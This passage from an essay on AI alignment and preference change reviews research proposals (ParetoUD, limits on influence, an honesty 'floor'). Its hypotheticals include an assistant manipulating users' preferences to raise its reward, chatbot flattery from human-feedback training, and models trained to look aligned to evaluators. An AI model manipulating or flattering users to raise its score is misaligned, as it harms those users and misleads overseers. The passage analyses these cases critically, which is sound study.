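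An assistant that serves the original Alice encourages her to eat well, for a score of 8. One that serves whatever Alice it ends up with soothes her, because it would get 9 from a guilt-free Alice and only 8 from an unchanged one. Carroll and colleagues also propose a more cautious rule, *ParetoUD*. It permits only policies that every version of the person the AI could produce would like at least as much as inaction. From these it picks one that no other permitted policy improves on for one version without being worse for another. Under this rule, the assistant looks for lower prices. It can't encourage Alice to eat well, because the guilt-free Alice gives that 2 and would give inaction 4, and it can't soothe her, because the original Alice gives soothing −5.

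Each rule has a drawback. Serving the earlier self can lock people into whatever they wanted at the start. Carroll and colleagues imagine Charlie, who begins using a therapy chatbot while he still approves of some unhealthy ways of thinking. A chatbot that serves his initial preferences will encourage those habits, even if he would have come to question them. They also imagine Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist by showing him certain material. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns his preferences, it will keep him that way and draw him back in if he loses interest.

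An AI that serves people's earlier selves can still change them. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek has a great ambition to be a poet, and an AI that serves this ambition pushes him to become one. Once he is a poet, he hates poetry, but the AI keeps him writing it because the original Derek would have wanted that.

An AI that serves a person's later self is free to make that self easy to please. Carroll and colleagues think the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback resembles this, because people rate a reply after reading it and the reply can influence the rating. They suggest this may help explain chatbots' flattery, which raised users' ratings in the experiments described earlier.

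Scoring each moment by what the person wants at that moment can also reward manipulation. Bob at first gives exposure to conspiracy material a score of −100. Once it has changed him, he gives each further exposure +100. Over three steps the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so the AI scores higher by converting him than by leaving him alone.

ParetoUD would protect Bob, because his original self prefers inaction. It would also forbid almost anything that would help someone already in trouble. The addict at her worst would rather nobody interfered, so a clinic following this rule could not treat her against her wishes. The rule gives a veto to every version of a person that the AI could bring about, including versions that will never exist. If an AI could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, that possible Bob can veto the AI's plans even if the AI never tries to change him. Carroll and colleagues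 acknowledge that in many settings the only permitted policy may be to do nothing.

The paper compares eight rules. One judges the AI by the preferences people would have developed without it, which means giving up on improving those preferences. The paper classifies CEV as a rule that privileges one set of preferences. According to the paper, this is fine if the set is a good one, but someone has to choose it.

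The choice cannot rest on the numbers alone, because different stories can fit the same numbers. Suppose Alice is dangerously thin and originally asked the assistant to refuse to order her anything but salad. The assistant soothes her fear of food, she starts to eat, and she is glad. All the scores in the table could stay the same, but most of us would now want the assistant to soothe her. Carroll and colleagues make this point about Bob's case, where some other stories make the AI's influence look desirable. They remain cautiously hopeful, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of which self to serve.

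### Limits on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, think ParetoUD would usually recommend doing nothing. They regard influence on people's preferences as natural and unavoidable, and want to govern it. They sketch an approach in which an AI tries to improve a person's well-being within several limits on how it may change the person. Well-being here includes objective flourishing as well as satisfied preferences.

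One limit is *reflective endorsement*. Let τ be the whole course of events up to a final time T, and θ_T the person's preferences at that time. The AI may follow a policy only if

D(τ; θ_T) ≤ ε,

where D measures how dissatisfied the person is, looking back from θ_T, and ε is the amount of dissatisfaction we are willing to allow. D is high if the person would prefer some readily available change to what happened. The guilt-free Alice would change nothing, so soothing her passes. The retreat passes too, if we put the question to the convert a year later. The AI's influence on θ_T is also an influence on the judge.

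Kanwal and Tran mention that one could instead require endorsement over a period of time. That would take Alice's objections into account if the period began before she changed. It would also take into account the objections a patient raised during her first weeks at the clinic.

Their limit on influence does more to protect Alice. It compares her preferences under the AI's policy with those she would have had under some baseline, such as no intervention. The gap at any one time must stay below one limit, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay below another. Suppose her concern for her health would stay at 8 out of 10 without the assistant, but falls to 7, 5, 3 and 2 over four months of soothing. The gaps are 1, 3, 5 and 6, which add up to 15. If the limit on the sum is 10, the assistant may not do this, however pleased she would be.

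This constraint does not depend on Alice's approval, but it does not depend on the direction of the change either. Suppose the addict's concern for her health would have stayed at 2, and the clinic raises it to 3, 5, 7 and 8. The gaps are the same as Alice's, so the same limit would forbid the treatment.

Kanwal and Tran also require that the AI not make people's factual errors worse, at least where the errors affect what they want. The assistant may not tell Alice that burgers are harmless, but it could still stop mentioning her health, or truthfully tell her how much happier she has been since she stopped worrying. They deliberately limit this rule to facts and exclude moral disagreement, so the assistant would correct the fox who believes the grapes are sour but not the fox who has lost his appetite.

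Two further limits could work in a manipulator's favour. *Inner coherence* restricts conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values. The guilt-free Alice meets this limit better than the original Alice, who is in conflict whenever she walks past a burger bar. Under the other limit, the AI keeps people's options open when it is unsure what they really want. This helps while Alice is wavering, but a thorough conversion leaves a person with clear and settled preferences, so the AI would grow more confident about them and have less reason to preserve the option of changing back.

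Kanwal and Tran admit that using no intervention as the baseline suits the purpose of limiting manipulation but is insufficient where people's existing preferences encode structural harm, such as discrimination, addiction or violence. In such cases an AI may have to intervene to preserve someone's agency. The contented woman may be one of these cases. If nobody intervenes, her preferences will stay as they are, so an AI that made her want more would exceed the limit. A different baseline could allow that change. In education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the AI with a human tutor, though someone would still have to choose the tutor. They accept that their framework cannot determine which changes are improvements without further moral commitments, and they regard making those commitments explicit as one of its main purposes.

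### Rules for the AI's own conduct

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) make such commitments about how the AI behaves. They want every AI to meet a "floor" whatever its users prefer. Its objective is competence, meaning that it solves the user's problem, and it must stay factually accurate, honest and lawful while doing so. Above the floor, it can adapt to people's different values.

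They point out that outsiders can check each part of the floor without asking whether anyone approves. A forecast turns out right or wrong, and a business plan either produces a working business or doesn't. To check honesty, we can compare what the AI says with the probabilities it assigns internally. Lawfulness, in their sense, mainly means not undermining the predictable and impartial application of rules.

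Bribery shows why Kazeev and Phan distrust preferences. In one survey, fewer than half the respondents in Iraq and Lebanon said that taking a bribe on duty was never justifiable. Kazeev and Phan interpret this tolerance as a rational adaptation to bad institutions, much as other writers interpret adaptive preferences. An AI that shared this tolerance would help people pay bribes and so help keep those institutions going.

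The honesty floor would stop Alice's assistant from lying to soothe her, and also from telling a lie that would do her good, such as exaggerating how well a diet works so that she sticks to it. Kazeev and Phan make honesty a limit that the AI may not weigh against outcomes, because an AI that aimed only at results would learn that some lies help people.

But the floor does not settle which Alice an assistant should serve. The original Alice wants to be healthy and the later one wants to enjoy her food, and an honest and accurate assistant could serve either. Kazeev and Phan measure competence against the user's goal, and they treat a dispute over the goal itself as a legitimate disagreement about values.

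The floor also seems too low to rule out some of the things they object to. They object to AI that endorses hitting children where most people approve of it, but they report that hitting children at home is lawful in more than 130 jurisdictions. An accurate AI would have to mention that hitting harms children. But a parent who accepted this and still thought obedience mattered more would not clearly be asking the AI to violate the floor.

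Critics say that the floor expresses the values of one culture. Kazeev and Phan accept that they can only defend it from within a tradition. They reply that each part of the floor is held to a standard other than what a population prefers, and that people need accuracy, honesty and predictable rules to achieve almost any goal. This is a good reason for the convert to want accurate information, but a weaker reason for his leaders to want him to have it about their methods. Kazeev and Phan also defend the floor as what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want. If they need that defence, they too are relying on a kind of reflective endorsement, and the dilemma about what gives a constraint its authority applies to them.

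They say that CEV, by contrast, is "volitional all the way down". An AI following CEV would deceive people for their own good if idealised people approved of it, while an AI that respected the floor would not. They note that CEV already presupposes part of the floor, since an AI must get the facts right to predict what people would want if they knew more.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, by Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll and others, also denies that an AI should simply match people's preferences. As Kazeev and Phan describe it, the paper proposes that everyone with a stake in an AI should negotiate the standards it follows. Kazeev and Phan object that if the negotiators already hold bad values, the procedure may endorse those values. The convert's fellow members, for instance, could negotiate politely and agree to bar outsiders from the retreat.

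### Models that approve of their training

Developers can also train an AI to hold certain values and then ask what it thinks of them. Kazeev and Phan regard training on a written constitution as an early step towards their floor. A model trained on such a document might say it agrees with every word and give sensible reasons. As with the convert, its agreement is almost no evidence about the document if the training would have produced the same agreement with any other. Kazeev and Phan also warn that training on people's preferences pressures a system to look aligned to its evaluators, so the model's answer may just be one that evaluators tend to reward.

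A developer could test for such automatic agreement by training two copies of the model, each on a document that contradicts the other's, as in Rawls's case of the two converts. If one copy objects to a passage despite its training, the developer has more reason to reexamine that passage, though the objection might also come from something else in the model's training.
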